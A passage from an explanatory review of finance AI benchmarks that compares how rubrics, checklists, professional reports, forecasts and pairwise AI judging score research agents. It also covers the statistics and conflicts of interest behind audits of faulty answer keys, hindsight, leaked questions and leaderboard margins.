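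A language model also wrote each rubric, in a single pass. The checks focused more on whether the documents support each move than on whether the analysts had said it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric could therefore differ from the conversation it was based on. They plan to link each move to a passage of the transcript in the next version.

Even a faithful rubric would reflect the views of only two people. Outside reviewers of the tasks mostly agreed with the analysts about which questions mattered, but disagreed more about the answers. This is a good reason to give credit for asking the right questions. However, Hedge-Bench's instructions list the themes the agent should address, so the benchmark does little to test whether a model can choose the questions itself.

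The rubric also gives no credit for ideas that the analysts didn't have. A Claude Opus agent analyzing Iridium argued that regulators reserve the company's frequencies for safety services because of how its signals travel, and that this reservation keeps competitors out for 10 to 15 years. Human reviewers considered this link new and worth pursuing, but it earned no credit beyond that for the move the agent had already made.

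### Marking against a fixed list of points

FrontierFinance (Samaya) uses a long checklist instead of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues had finance experts divide an investor's work into six kinds of request, from searching for new ideas to following a company's earnings, and write open-ended queries for each. The queries are as vague as real requests, for example asking about a company's "last earnings call". One panel of experts then removed subjective and repeated criteria from the checklist, and another checked that a grader could answer each remaining one with yes or no from public evidence.

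The experts labelled each criterion as either supplementary or must-have, meaning that an answer is significantly incomplete without it. Unlike with a dealbreaker, an answer that misses a must-have loses credit only for that criterion. Three AI judges vote on each criterion, and an answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. Zhang and colleagues then average the scores across queries, giving each query equal weight, as Rogo does for BigFinanceBench.

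They report one score for all criteria and another for the must-haves alone.

| System | All criteria | Must-haves only |
|---|---|---|
| Samaya's own agent (high effort) | 56.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8% | 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.4% | 56.4% |

Samaya's lead over Fable 5 shrinks from 6.8 points to 4.1 when only the must-haves count, which means much of the lead comes from details the experts considered optional. Samaya keeps its unpublished queries partly for internal development. If it tuned its agent on them, the agent may have learned which details Samaya's experts like to see.

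The best systems scored 33% on searches for investment ideas and 39% on questions about whole industries or the economy. These requests also have the least definite answers. One query asks how Booking, Expedia and Airbnb compare with "other top Online Travel Agencies". A must-have criterion requires the answer to name Trip.com and MakeMyTrip as the other agencies because each has a market value above $10 billion, a threshold the query doesn't mention. An analyst who chose Tripadvisor instead of MakeMyTrip would fail that criterion and any others about MakeMyTrip.

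Another query asks how the AI strategies of Alphabet and Microsoft have diverged over eight quarters. The first must-have for the answer is that Alphabet describes AI as a profound platform shift central to its mission, which a good comparison could easily leave out.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts might give different but equally valid answers to such queries. They argue that this evens out over many queries, so a higher score still indicates better analysis. Averaging removes accidental differences, but it doesn't help a system that consistently selects or frames information differently from Samaya's experts. The Agentic Analyst's *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, an audit by a competitor, makes the related objection that such a list rewards the closest copy of one analyst's answer.

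*FinDeepResearch* (Zhu, Ng and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this vagueness by prescribing the structure of the whole report. It asks agents for reports on 64 companies in eight countries or territories. Every report must have the same six sections and 18 subsections, and the marker checks 247 items in each, or 15,808 in total. The benchmark is unrelated to JPMorganChase's similarly named Deep FinResearch Bench.

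Items that ask a model to find or calculate a figure are worth one mark each, and items that ask it to summarise or interpret are worth two. A whole report is worth 350 marks, which implies 144 one-mark items and 103 two-mark items. Summaries and interpretation therefore make up 59% of the marks, an unusually large share for a finance benchmark.

The marking depends on the item:

- For figures and other concrete answers, an AI judge decides whether the answer matches the reference.
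- For summaries, a language model picks three to five claims from the reference, and the judge counts how many of them the answer contains.
- For more complex reasoning, a language model acting as a finance expert turns the reference into a ten-point marking scheme, and the judge applies it.

The evaluation depends on reference reports that language models drafted. Several models wrote each section, the most common answer went into the draft, and at least two experts then verified each item. This is a sensible way to establish a company's total liabilities. For interpretations, it favours the most common view, although Haque and colleagues, who built Deep FinResearch Bench, say that good research should offer insights that differ from the market consensus.

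The reference answer on "profitability and earnings quality" for one company includes only that its profit and margins fell. GPT-5 with web search wrote that margins had shrunk but that positive operating cash flow supported the quality of earnings, meaning that the profit was turning into cash. Zhu and colleagues use GPT-5's answer as an example of a poor result, although it contains more about earnings quality than the reference answer does.

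OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches the web repeatedly and then writes a long report, had the best overall score, 37.9 out of 100. The best score for finding figures was 59.5, and the best for interpretation was 20.3. Some interpretation items have concrete answers, so differences of opinion aren't the only reason for that low score. No agent scored above 17.0 on the section about share prices. Calculating a share's volatility over a year, for example, requires daily prices, which the agents struggled to get.

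### Comparing AI reports with professionals' reports

Haque and colleagues used reports that professionals had already sold to investors instead of writing an answer key. They collected 100 reports on 25 large US companies from two unnamed research firms. Each report was published before the company announced its results for the first or second quarter of fiscal 2025. They gave the deep research agents of OpenAI, Google, xAI (Grok) and Perplexity a description of the professional reports' structure and had them write reports on the same companies.

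GPT-5 scored each report from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on four qualities. The table gives the average scores for reports in the style of Firm A.

| Author | Comprehensiveness | Assumptions | Coherence | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 2.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.73 | 2.84 |
| Gemini | 2.09 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.31 |
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| OpenAI | 2.00 | 1.45 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 2.02 |
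| Grok | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.02 |

The professionals were clearly better on depth and coherence. Firm A's reports were weakest at stating and justifying assumptions, and Gemini did slightly better there.

The choice of professional matters as much as the choice of agent. Firm B's reports averaged 1.96, less than the 2.31 Gemini averaged with reports in the style of Firm A. When Gemini followed Firm B's structure, its average fell to 1.78. This 0.53-point drop is as large as the gap between Gemini and Firm A, so part of an agent's score reflects the template in its instructions.

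Haque and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge after comparing three models with eight human experts. GPT-5 matched the experts' marks in 80.0% of comparisons, against 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages are consistent with about 80 comparisons in total. The main finding depends on GPT-5 being as fair to professionals' reports as to AI agents' reports, but the test covered only the latter.

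AI judges can also mistake length for quality. In *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), three AI judges scored explanations of trading decisions from 1 to 5. Correct explanations of at most 60 tokens (roughly 45 words) scored 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones, even though the judges agreed fairly well with one another overall (average kappa 0.72). The decisions were based on an hour of price movements, not company research, but a similar bias would penalise an analyst who put the case against Calder in two sentences.

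A well-written report can also be wrong. Haque and colleagues extracted the factual claims from each AI report and checked them against the sources it cited. Gemini's reports got the highest marks of the AI reports, but their sources supported only 69.6% of their claims, compared with 86.0% for OpenAI's reports, which got some of the lowest marks.

### Waiting to see who was right

Forecasts in a report eventually get a correct answer. Haque and colleagues measure the error with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE). If A is the actual figure, F is the forecast and n is the number of companies,

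SMAPE = (100% ÷ n) × the sum of |A − F| ÷ ((|A| + |F|) ÷ 2)

If an analyst forecasts revenue of $880 million for Calder and the actual figure is $800 million, the error is 80 ÷ 840, or 9.5%. A forecast of $720 million is also off by $80 million, but its error is 80 ÷ 760, or 10.5%, so the measure penalizes forecasts that are too high slightly less than those that are too low.

The measure penalizes misses much more heavily when the figures are near zero. If the analyst forecasts a profit of $5 million and Calder loses $5 million, the error is 10 ÷ 5, or 200%, the maximum. The same $10 million miss on revenue counts as an error of about 1%.

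The table shows the average errors for Firm A's reports and the agents' versions of them, in per cent.

| Figure | Firm A | Grok | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.6 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 22.6 | 23.9 |
| EBITDA | 6.6 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 22.5 | 38.6 |
| Operating income | 5.3 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| Net income | 7.4 | 14.3 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 18.8 |
| Free cash flow | 51.9 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 9.5 | 15.6 |
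| Earnings per share | 27.6 | 27.2 | 39.1 | 27.2 | 33.6 |
| Overall, as published | 17.1 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 27.6 |

Firm A led narrowly overall. It was far better than every agent at forecasting revenue and most measures of profit, but far worse at forecasting free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid for its investments. Free cash flow can be close to zero, so a few companies may account for much of the 51.9%.

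The overall ranking also depends on how the rows are combined. A simple average of the six rows gives Grok 17.1% and Firm A 18.3%, the reverse of the published order. Without the free cash flow row, Grok averages 18.1% and Firm A 11.5%.

Haque and colleagues also test the reports' target prices. They treat a target at least 10% above the current share price as a recommendation to buy, one at least 10% below it as a recommendation to sell, and anything in between as a hold. After three and six months, they check whether the share price rose after each buy recommendation and fell after each sell recommendation.

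| Author | Right direction, 3 months | Right direction, 6 months | Average error of target price, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 64.5% | 53.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI | 63.3% | 76.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemini | 72.7% | 61.9% | 28.0% |
| Perplexity | 68.3% | 71.8% | 19.1% |
| Grok | 51.4% | 61.8% | 49.3% |

The writers of the highest-rated reports were the least accurate at predicting direction over six months. Firm B's professionals, whose reports GPT-5 rated much lower than Firm A's, were right 83.3% of the time over the same period. GPT-4o, an older model with ordinary web search, was right 84.2% of the time at both horizons and had the smallest average error in its six-month targets, 12.5%, but its reports scored only 1.50 for quality.

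Chance could explain much of this. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 20 to 40 recommendations, and GPT-4o's 84.2% would fit 16 out of 19. With 30 recommendations, the margin of error on Firm A's 53.3% is about 18 points either way. Haque and colleagues' paper also reports two different three-month accuracies for OpenAI's agent on the same style of report, 63.3% in the main comparison and 80.0% in a later one with web-search models.

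The direction of the whole market matters too. If 70% of the companies' shares rise, an agent that always says "buy" will be right 70% of the time without any analysis. Haque and colleagues therefore use a second measure, signed recommendation loss, which compares each share with the S&P 500 index. If e is the share's return minus the index's,

- a buy loses |e| if the share does worse than the index
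- a sell loses |e| if the share does better
- a hold loses 0.33 × |e| if the difference is more than five percentage points

Suppose Calder's shares rise 8% while the index rises 15%. A buy is right on direction but loses 0.07 on this measure, a hold loses 0.023, and a sell loses nothing. (The formula printed in the paper would also give a hold the full 0.07 loss, but the explanation beside it applies that penalty only to wrong buys and sells.) After three months, Firm A and Gemini had nearly equal losses, at 0.036 and 0.037. After six months, OpenAI had a smaller loss than Firm A, at 0.052 against 0.070.

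Even a perfect measure would need more time. Research firms usually set target prices for the next 12 months, and every author in the table reached more of its targets after six months than after three. Chang and colleagues point out that an investment thesis can look wrong for two quarters and prove correct over five years. Nobody can check whether Calder's spare parts protect it in a recession until one happens.

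The agents may also have known more than the professionals. Haque and colleagues generated the AI reports after the professional ones had come out, in some cases after the company had published its results. They told the agents to use only information from before the professional report's date, and found that nearly all the citations complied. But an agent can read a later article without citing it, and a model may have learned about later events in training. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the McCombs School of Business, cites research in which models' apparent skill at predicting share prices fell by half or more on data they hadn't seen.

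Any such leak would help the agents but not the professionals, so it can't explain Firm A's lead on revenue and profit, and may have narrowed it. The agents' good results on share prices are less convincing because a leak could have inflated them.

### Choosing the better of two reports

A judge may be able to tell which of two reports is better without being able to say how good either one is. Primer's *Lessons from Building Evals for Financial AI Agents* recommends comparing reports in pairs when evaluating equity research. Primer sells an AI agent that does such research, and the essay describes the company's own tests.

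Primer mainly argues that scores stop distinguishing between reports once the reports are competent. A judge might give one report 9 out of 10, forget it, and then give another report the same score. Comparing the two side by side, the same judge might easily prefer one. Primer also recommends using the strongest available models as judges, giving them the raw data so that they can check the reports' claims, and repeating the comparisons because both the agents and the judges vary from run to run.

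The best scores in the benchmarks above were 56%, 37.9% and 1.92 out of 4, still far below the ceiling that Primer describes. The Iridium answer is a better argument for Primer's method. A judge comparing it with an ordinary answer could prefer it for linking physics and regulation, which no rubric had anticipated.

An AI judge's side-by-side marking is also easy to check against human marking. The London Stock Exchange Group's *Judging AI with AI* notes that human experts can follow almost the same instructions as the judge.

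To turn these choices into a ranking, a benchmark maker can give each report a strength and find the strengths that fit the results best. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that report A beats report B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are their strengths. Equal reports each win half the time, and a report with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used this model to rank their queries by difficulty, with three AI judges comparing about 77,000 pairs. They then applied the scale to 27 questions from Finance Agent v2, for which they had experts' working times. The experts' median time rose from 20 minutes for the easiest quarter of the questions to 60 minutes for the hardest quarter. AI judges can therefore rank questions by difficulty in a way that fits evidence from people. Judging the quality of an argument is probably harder, since FinAR-Bench's AI judges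 rated DeepSeek-R1's interpretations highly, but the human expert who read one did not.

A ranking doesn't show whether the top agent is good enough to use, since an agent can win by writing the better of two bad reports. A reliable ranking also takes many comparisons. If a judge prefers agent A's reports to agent B's 60% of the time, and the test covers 25 companies, A will win most of the comparisons in only about 85% of such tests.

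Primer's published results are hard to assess because it was also a contestant. A ranking by someone who sells none of the competing agents would be more useful. According to Primer's blog, the training company Wall Street Prep had tested several AI agents on a financial modelling task. Primer added its own agent and had AI judges score the workbooks side by side, and its website now advertises that it ranked first. The essay also gives Primer's score on Daloopa's FinRetrieval as 100%, but Primer's *From 90% to 100%* (2026) limits that figure to the British, American and EU part of the test that Primer covers.

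### Using one firm's judgement as the standard

An investment firm may not need a standard that every expert accepts, since it mainly wants a model that agrees with its own investors. The hedge fund Bridgewater tested for this agreement on six tasks in which a model filters documents. Su and colleagues, who describe the work in a joint publication with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, count an answer as correct if it matches the label that Bridgewater's investors would give.

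A news article about a small company's stock market listing is financially relevant, but it would not interest a Bridgewater investor, who bets on whole economies. An analyst looking for small companies might read it first. The same model could therefore score well at Bridgewater and badly at another firm.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with the investors only about half the time when the instructions just stated the task. Detailed instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised agreement to around 75%. One helpful change was telling the models to separate "relevant but uninteresting" articles from interesting ones. The best of these models reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% the investors expect from a trustworthy tool. A smaller open model that Bridgewater trained on its own labels reached 84.7%, at less than a tenth of the cost per task.

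Bridgewater first bought its labels from a vendor that used non-experts, and many were wrong. It then trained a model on these labels and sent experts only the examples where the model's answer still differed from the label. This saves a lot of expert time, but it misses any wrong label that the model has learned to reproduce. Bridgewater used the method only to clean the training data, and measured the final scores on separate examples.

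Both companies have an interest in the result, since Bridgewater is promoting its AI research and Thinking Machines sells the training tool Bridgewater used. The account also omits how often two Bridgewater investors give the same document the same label. If they agree 95% of the time, a model at 84.7% falls well short of that rate, but if they agree 85% of the time, it matches them about as well as they match each other.

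## Errors in answer keys, hindsight, leaked questions and chance

Bridgewater could correct its wrong labels because it had its own experts to check them. People who use a public leaderboard rarely read the answer keys behind it. They also can't tell from a score whether a model looked up events from after the question's date, saw the question in training or was lucky.

### An audit of Samaya's answer keys

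In August 2026 a former hedge fund analyst, writing as The Agentic Analyst, read all 220 questions in FrontierFinance (Samaya) and their answer keys by hand, then checked them again with language models. The analyst found 163 of the keys (74%) faulty and considered the problem in 75 of them bad enough for a correct answer to fail.

| Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A list of companies that the question doesn't define | The "top 10" quantum computing companies include Atos, which was restructuring its debt, but not IonQ |
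| One analyst's opinion treated as fact | 191 of the 199 criteria for a question on Norwegian Cruise Line copy a single debt model, with its arbitrary assumptions |
| Marking something the question didn't ask for | The question is about Molson Coors' sales volumes, but 52 of the 53 must-have data criteria are for net sales |
| Criteria that contradict each other | Expected earnings growth lifts share prices, but earnings growth and share prices are negatively correlated |
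| Wrong figures | Two makers of cash machines share 59% of a $25.29 billion market, but have only $2.6 billion of revenue each |
| Wrong period | A question dated 9 October 2025 asks for Simon Property's latest reported quarter, and the key uses the one to 31 March |

The Norwegian Cruise Line example is the hardest to defend, because an analyst who builds a different but equally careful debt model could lose 96% of the credit.

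Other examples are weaker. Both statements about earnings can be true, because share prices can rise on expected profits yet fall when reported profits grow, for instance if interest rates rise at the same time. The Simon Property figures in the answer key are one reported quarter out of date, rather than two as the auditor says, because the company had almost certainly not yet reported the quarter that had ended nine days earlier.

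Two questions about the payments company Marqeta are nearly identical and are dated three days apart. One answer key has 8 criteria and the other has 44, including 30 for a table of figures that neither question asks for. The same system scored 12 points higher on one question than on the other, but each criterion in the shorter key is worth 12.5 points, so the grading of a single criterion could account for the gap.

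### How well the audit holds up

The auditor competes with Samaya and says so. To test for bias, it mixed 73 of the faulted keys with 20 apparently sound ones, removed the labels and had AI agents review them. One agent argued that the key was faulty, a second defended it, and a third decided whether a correct answer would fail. The auditor ran the procedure twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and once with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

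| Verdict | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a problem (of the 73 faulted keys) | 67 | 73 | 67 |
| Would fail a correct answer (of the same 73) | 54 | 29 | 26 |
| Same decision on a second run (of 20 cases) | 11 | 19 | – |

Both models also found a problem in five of the 20 keys (25%) that the auditor considered sound, compared with 92% of the keys it flagged. The auditor therefore did pick out worse keys. But "has a problem" is a loose standard, because the average key has 52.5 criteria and an agent told to attack it will usually find something.

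The models disagreed much more about severity. They gave the same verdict on 42 of the 73 keys, a Cohen's kappa of 0.23. The auditor concludes that the models weren't deciding at random. That is consistent with Claude's results, but GPT repeated its decision in 11 of 20 cases, about what chance would give.

A third model, acting as arbitrator, judged 39 of 72 keys bad enough that a correct answer would be marked wrong. Such keys make up 12% of the benchmark counting only the 26 that both models agreed on, or 34% counting all 75 that the auditor flagged. The recheck didn't cover the other 90 faulted keys, so it can't confirm the total of 163.

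On 28 November, Samaya's launch post for the benchmark included no reply to the audit and no correction. No independent party seems to have published a check of the audit, though anyone could do one because the auditor has released every verdict with the criteria behind it.

### Do the faulty keys explain the low scores?

The auditor also argues that the faulty keys affected the scores. All eleven systems then on the leaderboard scored worse on kinds of request with more faulty keys. For Samaya's own agent, the correlation between faulty keys and scores was −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The table shows three of the six kinds of request, with scores and difficulty rankings from Zhang and colleagues.

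| Kind of request | Faulty keys | Difficulty (percentile) | Samaya's agent (high effort) | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding investment ideas | 17 of 17 | 93.9 | 36.2% | 33.3% |
| Financial data | 55 of 70 | 86.1 | 59.5% | 55.6% |
| Earnings and events | 16 of 36 | 52.7 | 75.1% | 63.9% |

The three rank in the same order by difficulty as by faults in their answer keys. Open-ended requests are harder to answer and harder to write a key for, so they would have low scores and many faulty keys even if the faults lowered no one's score.

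Difficulty fits the scores less well than the faults do, though. Across all six kinds of request, difficulty has a correlation of about −0.75 with the scores of Samaya's agent. Requests about a single company rank as the easiest, but Fable 5 scored only 40.5% on them. This slightly favours the auditor's explanation, but six data points are too few to separate two such closely related explanations.

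The difficulty ranking also depends on the keys. The AI judges that compared the queries also saw the criteria, and an arbitrary list of ten companies there makes a question look harder.

A direct test would be to correct the faulty keys and regrade the same answers. The auditor couldn't do that because Samaya hadn't published the results for each question.

### Faulty keys in other benchmarks

The Agentic Analyst had already examined two other benchmarks. In Daloopa's FinRetrieval, about 11 of the 500 published answers (2.2%) were wrong. Most were mechanical slips, such as transposed digits or a decimal comma read as a decimal point.

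Six of BigFinanceBench's 50 public questions (12%) had problems, none of which were typing errors. Some reference answers contradicted their own inputs, and one calculation gave fund managers more in carry, their share of the fund's profits, than the fund had earned.

This estimate rests on only six questions, so even if the public questions are typical, the true rate for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Experts had redone every calculation, but Rogo kept only questions that AI systems failed, which raises the share of wrong keys.

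Evidence also comes from researchers who had no dispute with these companies. Tang, E and colleagues updated 15.6% of the questions they took from four public datasets for *FinanceReasoning*, a benchmark of financial calculations. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong keys and marking faults, such as rejecting "4.00" when the key has "4". A programmer can fix marking faults, but ambiguous questions and wrong keys need an expert.

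A wrong answer key usually makes every good model lose the same mark, so it distorts the scores more than the ranking. But a key that reflects one firm's habits can also change the ranking, because that firm's agent may follow them.

### Hindsight

Every query in FrontierFinance (Samaya) has a date, and a fair answer uses only what an analyst could have known then. But the systems searched the web in 2026, so they could read about what happened later and present it as foresight. One query, dated 9 September 2024, asks what four possible outcomes of the coming US elections would mean for markets. Another, dated three days later, asks what could stop the retailer Target from reaching its goals.

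The Agentic Analyst found that the public harness instructed models to answer as if it were 1 March 2026, even for much older queries. But Zhang and colleagues report that each system received the query's own date, and their published instructions have a space for it. The public harness may differ from the version they ran.

Either way, the web search tools had no date limit. Samaya's agent had a partial one, because its in-house index left out documents dated after the query. If hindsight helped, it probably helped Samaya's competitors more.

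Zhang and colleagues left out queries that ask for predictions, and argue that this makes web pages published after a query's date less of a problem. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the problem remains. The grading criteria reflect what was known on the query's date, so information about later events can raise an answer's score only by leading the model to points already in the key.

Hindsight can even lower an agent's score. Suppose a query dated March 2026 asks for Calder's revenue in 2025. An agent that searches a year later, after Calder has sold a division, may find the restated figure of $720 million and be marked wrong because the answer key has the original $800 million.

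A harness can enforce the query's date in its tools instead of asking the model to respect it. Filings are easy to restrict because EDGAR records when each one arrived, and a share-price tool can stop at the query's date. Web pages are harder because publishers revise them, often without changing the date at the top.

The safest method is to let the agent search only copies of web pages saved before the query's date. Zhang and colleagues rejected this because such a collection is much smaller and less varied than the open web. Running one system with and without the date limits would at least show how much hindsight matters.

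Restricting a model's tools can't remove what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues expect this problem to grow as newer models train on later text, and they suggest writing new versions of the queries with later dates.

### Leaked questions

Contamination is a worse form of the same problem, because the answer itself may be in the model's training data. Benchmark makers hold back most of their questions to prevent it. Finance Agent v2, for example, has 27 public questions, 450 that developers can license and 450 private ones.

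Vals AI used only the private questions for its version 2 ranking. These aren't entirely secret, because every test sends them to the companies whose models are being tested. Grading also sends the answer keys to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models serve as the three judges. Keeping the questions and keys out of training data therefore depends on all these companies not training on their customers' requests.

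Developers can also prepare for the private set without seeing it by training on the licensed set, because Vals AI drew all three sets with the same mix of categories and difficulty. Some of the improvement would be real skill, and some would be familiarity with how Vals AI's experts write questions.

Keeping questions private also hides errors in their answer keys. If BigFinanceBench's 878 private questions have problems as often as its public ones, about 100 of them are faulty, and only Rogo can find out which. Wang and colleagues say they will consider researchers' requests for more access.

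One way to detect a leak is to check whether a model scores higher on public questions than on private ones, but this works poorly when there are few public questions. On the 27 public questions of Finance Agent v2, chance alone can move a score by almost 19 points either way, so only a very large leak would be visible.

For 44 of the 45 pairs of models, the order on BigFinanceBench's 50 public questions is the same as on the full set. The public questions are therefore a good substitute for the full set for now, but they will stop being one as soon as developers train on them.

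Live questions are much harder to leak. Hu and colleagues point out that a model could answer Finance Agent's historical questions from memory, but not a question about today's share price. However, live questions suit only short lookups, and each one needs its own code to fetch the answer. Nobody can rerun the August 2025 test, because the prices have changed. The other 391 of FinSearchComp's 635 questions are historical and public, so they can leak.

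Invented companies are a third option. No model can have memorised that Calder's net debt is 1.8 times its EBITDA, because Calder doesn't exist. The benchmark maker can also raise Calder's debt by $100 million, which changes the right answer to 2.4, and ask again. A model that still gives 1.8 is probably repeating an old answer.

The drawbacks are that someone has to write consistent accounts, emails and news for each company, and that the agent never has to find its sources on the real web. *FinForge* (2026) examines whether partly synthetic finance questions can be both good and free of contamination.

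### How much of a score is chance

A score also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. If a model answers a share p of n right-or-wrong questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 220 questions and a score near 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 220), or 6.6 points either way.

| Questions | Benchmark of this size | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|
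| 27 | Finance Agent v2, public set | 18.9 points |
| 50 | BigFinanceBench, public set | 13.9 points |
| 220 | FrontierFinance (Samaya) | 6.6 points |
| 450 | Finance Agent v2, private test set | 4.6 points |
| 928 | BigFinanceBench, full set | 3.2 points |

The actual margin for FrontierFinance (Samaya) is smaller because its answers get partial credit. If every answer were marked either 0 or 100 and half were right, the marks would have a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 50 points. Partial marks cluster closer to the middle. If their standard deviation were 30 points, the margin would be 4.0 points.

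The 11,543 criteria aren't independent, because an agent that opens the wrong filing fails a whole group of them. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of 0.9 points, which is far too small.

Comparing two models on the same questions also removes some of the chance. A hard question lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference. If s is the standard deviation of each model's marks and r is the correlation between them,

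margin of the difference = 1.96 × s × √(2 × (1 − r) ÷ n)

With 220 questions and a standard deviation of 30 points in each model's marks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models' average marks is 5.6 points if their marks are uncorrelated, 4.0 if the correlation is 0.5 and 2.5 if it is 0.8.

Samaya's high-effort agent leads Claude Fable 5 by 6.8 points, which is larger than all three margins. The standard version leads by 3.7 points, which is convincing only if the marks are fairly closely correlated. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.4 points, which would be within the margin even at a correlation of 0.8. Samaya says in its launch post that the benchmark is large enough to compare systems "with statistical significance", but this is true only of the larger gaps.

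In the launch post, Samaya's agent scores 50.8%, 1.6 points ahead of Fable 5, and this is the lead the auditor criticises. The paper gives 52.9% for what is apparently the same version, although the post's scores for the four other models match the paper's. Samaya may have improved the agent, or it may have scored higher on a second run.

According to the auditor, each system on Samaya's leaderboard was run only once. Repeated runs average out the luck of a single attempt, such as which filing an agent happens to open first. If half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in a right-or-wrong test comes from this kind of luck, three runs of 220 questions would cut the margin of error from 6.6 points to 5.4. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 4.7, because the questions stay the same.

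Vals AI and Rogo run each model three times. Rogo also reports 95% intervals from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new sets of questions at random from the original set, where the same question can be drawn more than once, and measuring how much the score varies. A standard error calculated only from three runs would leave out the effect of chance in which questions were chosen for the test.

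The same caution applies to Finance Agent's leaderboard. If version 2.1 has 450 test questions like version 2, a single run scoring near 68% has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. In Vals AI's November ranking, the top 12 models are within 4.1 points of one another. Comparing models question by question and running each one three times would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to rank the top nine reliably.

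The top score on a long leaderboard is also usually inflated by luck. If ten equally good models' scores each have an independent standard error of two points, the highest score will be about three points above the models' true level on average.

### Who builds the benchmarks

Most of these benchmarks come from companies with something to sell.

| Company | What it sells | What its benchmark shows |
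|---|---|---|
| Samaya | An AI research agent for investors | Its own agent ranks first |
| Rogo | AI software for finance | General models struggle, and the software around them matters |
| Daloopa | A financial database | Agents do best with its database |
| ByteDance | The DouBao assistant | DouBao leads on questions about Greater China |
| Vals AI | Licences for its test questions | Developers can measure themselves against rivals |

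Data companies such as Surge AI and AfterQuery stand to gain from low scores, which suggest that AI developers need to buy more expert-written examples. The Agentic Analyst stands to gain from finding fault with Samaya.

None of this makes a result wrong. Rogo's agent helped choose the questions for BigFinanceBench but isn't among the ten models in the paper's ranking, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The paper discloses that two of its seven authors had moved to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 shares first place on rubric score.

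Companies also advertise scores on other people's benchmarks. Fintool's *Why General AI Falls Short in Finance* claims that its own product scores 90% on Finance Agent, against 55% for Claude. Such scores can be compared with Vals AI's ranking only if they come from the same private questions, marked in the same way.

A benchmark maker should also disclose who can see the private questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* does this for a mathematics test unrelated to either of the benchmarks called FrontierFinance. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the test's questions, owns them and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. Access to Samaya's reserved queries is a similar concern, since its own agent competes on queries from the same pool.

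### What a benchmark should publish

The Agentic Analyst recommends changes including repeated runs with error bars, date limits in the research tools, and more than one acceptable answer to questions that involve judgement. Rogo has released the most evidence. It published all 1,500 records of ten models attempting the 50 public questions three times each, so outsiders can mark the answers again.

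A benchmark maker who wants to keep the questions private could still publish:

- the score and cost of every run, with a margin that covers both the choice of questions and the luck of each run
- paired differences between neighbouring models on the leaderboard
- the dates of the test, the models' training cut-offs and any limits on searching
- who wrote, reviewed, bought or can see each set of questions
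- the number of wrong keys found so far, with a dated list of corrections

An outside expert could also check a random sample of the private questions under a confidentiality agreement. If 12 out of 100 had faulty answer keys, the estimated error rate for the full set would be 12%, give or take about six percentage points. Rogo could arrange this without publishing any of its 878 private questions.

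Once a benchmark maker knows which answer keys are in dispute, it should report how the models rank both with and without those questions. If the order stays the same, the dispute matters little to someone choosing a model. If it changes, the maker should mark the affected models as tied until experts settle the keys.
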